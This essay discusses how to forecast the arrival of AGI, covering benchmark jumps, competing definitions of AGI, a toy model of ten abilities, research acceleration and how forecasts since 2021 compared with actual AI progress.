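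Abrupt changes in test scores still happen. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that players must work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. OpenAI released a model later that year and reported a score of 99.9% in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

We would expect a rise this steep if a steadily improving skill passed quickly through the narrow range of difficulty that the games cover. If a time horizon doubles every four months, it grows from one hour to eight hours in a year, so a test made up of tasks in that range could go from mostly failures to mostly successes in about a year.

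A system can also reach a threshold on single tries before it can do so reliably. Suppose a model always gets 80 of 100 easy questions right and has a 90% chance on each of the other 20 (these numbers are invented). It would average 98% on a single try but get only about 92% of the questions right five times in a row. If the threshold for matching people were 95%, the model would pass on single tries but not if it had to answer each question correctly five times in a row.

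AI models also lack some skills that nearly everyone has. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test with 2,876 short visual questions that ordinary people find easy, showed consistent weaknesses in the models' visual perception. These gaps could close soon, but they mean that an AI system could prove major theorems before its visual perception is as reliable as a child's.

### One threshold or many?

Whether AGI has arrived when some abilities are still missing depends on the definition. Davidson's requires a program to match any human at virtually any cognitive task, at no greater cost. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The journalist Kevin Roose, quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, gives the usual definition as a general-purpose system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. He predicted that one or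 more companies would *claim* to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027, which is a different event from building it.

AI could meet a definition of AGI with the word "most" years before it meets one with "virtually any". Suppose human-level AI consists of ten abilities, and each has an independent 20% chance of reaching human level in every doubling of research effort. The next table shows the forecast under four definitions. The last three columns give the chance that AGI arrives in a particular doubling if it has not arrived before.

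| AGI requires | More likely than not by | 1st doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One named ability | 4th doubling | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Any five of the ten | 3rd doubling | 3% | 61% | 71% |
| Any nine of the ten | 9th doubling | Almost 0% | 7% | 26% |
| All ten | 13th doubling | Almost 0% | 1% | 11% |

Every row describes the same research and progress. Only the definition that requires one specific ability gives a constant chance of AGI per doubling. A forecaster who counts any five abilities as AGI expects it ten doublings earlier than one who requires all ten.

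Dan Hendrycks and colleagues quantified this unevenness in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Drawing on a long-established theory of human cognition, they divide intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, memory and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 did well in mathematics but scored zero for storing long-term memories.

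A graded definition changes what people can forecast. The doubling rule relies on not knowing how far away the difficulty threshold is. With a score, the threshold is 100% and the current level is known, so people can ask how fast the score is rising and which abilities are holding it back. But the score gives equal weight to abilities that may differ greatly in importance or difficulty. A system could also score 90% by mastering nine abilities and lacking the tenth, or by falling slightly short in all ten, and those two systems would be useful for very different things.

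The case for treating AGI as a single event rests on how much the last missing ability could speed up research. Suppose AI does half the work on a research project instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project goes twice as fast. If AI does 90% of the work, it goes ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. When AI takes over the final 1%, people no longer limit the speed, although computing power and experiments still do. On this view, a system that never needs human judgment differs in an important way from one that occasionally does.

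OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, its staff still use their own judgment to set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. If systems that could also do this arrived within a few months of each other, historians might reasonably give AGI a date.

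The case for gradual arrival is that AI changes research well before it can do all of it. METR estimated a twofold speed-up from systems that could not design a useful evaluation. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of AI engineering that deals with running trained models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks at Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, even though AI had by then proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

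The evidence so far favours gradual arrival for most definitions, because AI has reached human level at different times in different kinds of work. A strict definition still gives a single date, but the last ability to arrive could be a minor one. AI might transform science years before it could solve every visual puzzle, or it might solve every puzzle and still be too unreliable to work unsupervised. The argument from the last missing ability applies better to a narrower event, such as AI completing a whole research programme without human help. Forecasters could define that event more precisely than AGI, and they would probably learn more from predicting it.

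### Forecasts since 2021

The person in Davidson's thought experiment knows none of this. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that people who did follow the evidence mostly expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

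Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluates the forecasts for a single year more favourably. The table combines results from both.

| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), survey median | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use), survey median | 60% by end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security), survey median | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
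| FrontierMath, Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Solving a major open problem in mathematics, median AI researcher | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd made his FrontierMath forecast in August 2025, and it was higher than most. He gave two reasons why forecasts like it were too low. He had expected progress to fall partway back to its slower pre-2024 rate, and he had read test scores on a linear scale. Progress seemed to follow a logarithmic curve, on which going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. AI forecasters thus face the same choice between percentage and absolute gains as economists who measure research productivity.

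Outside tests of ability, forecasts have been less consistently too low. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. He thinks his forecast of the leading companies' revenue may turn out too high. Test scores and revenue are also different from AGI, so a forecaster whose FrontierMath prediction was far too low is not necessarily as wrong about when AI will be able to do everything people can.

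Davidson's estimate would have moved in the opposite direction during these years, because his method counts the continued absence of AGI and ignores what AI has learned to do. His central estimate for 2036 dropped to 4.6% when he assumed nobody had built AGI by 2025. That is a poor forecast for anyone who has seen AI solve problems researchers expected to stay open for another three decades.

Davidson's 4.6% can still serve as a starting point, as he intended. Suppose a forecaster starts there and judges that recent progress was five times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. The forecast rises to 19%. If the progress was twenty times as likely, it rises to 49%. Someone who starts from Davidson's figure and now gives AGI by 2036 a 50% chance is therefore claiming that the evidence favours it by about 21 to 1, and others can ask which evidence is that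 strong.

Test scores tend to rise together, and ten tests that improve for the same reason are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Some of the improvement also came from larger computers, and a forecaster who used Davidson's version based on computing power has already counted that growth. If a goal has no tests, no partial successes and no expert who has worked on it, a forecaster can't make any of these corrections, and a rough starting chance based on past effort may be the best estimate available.
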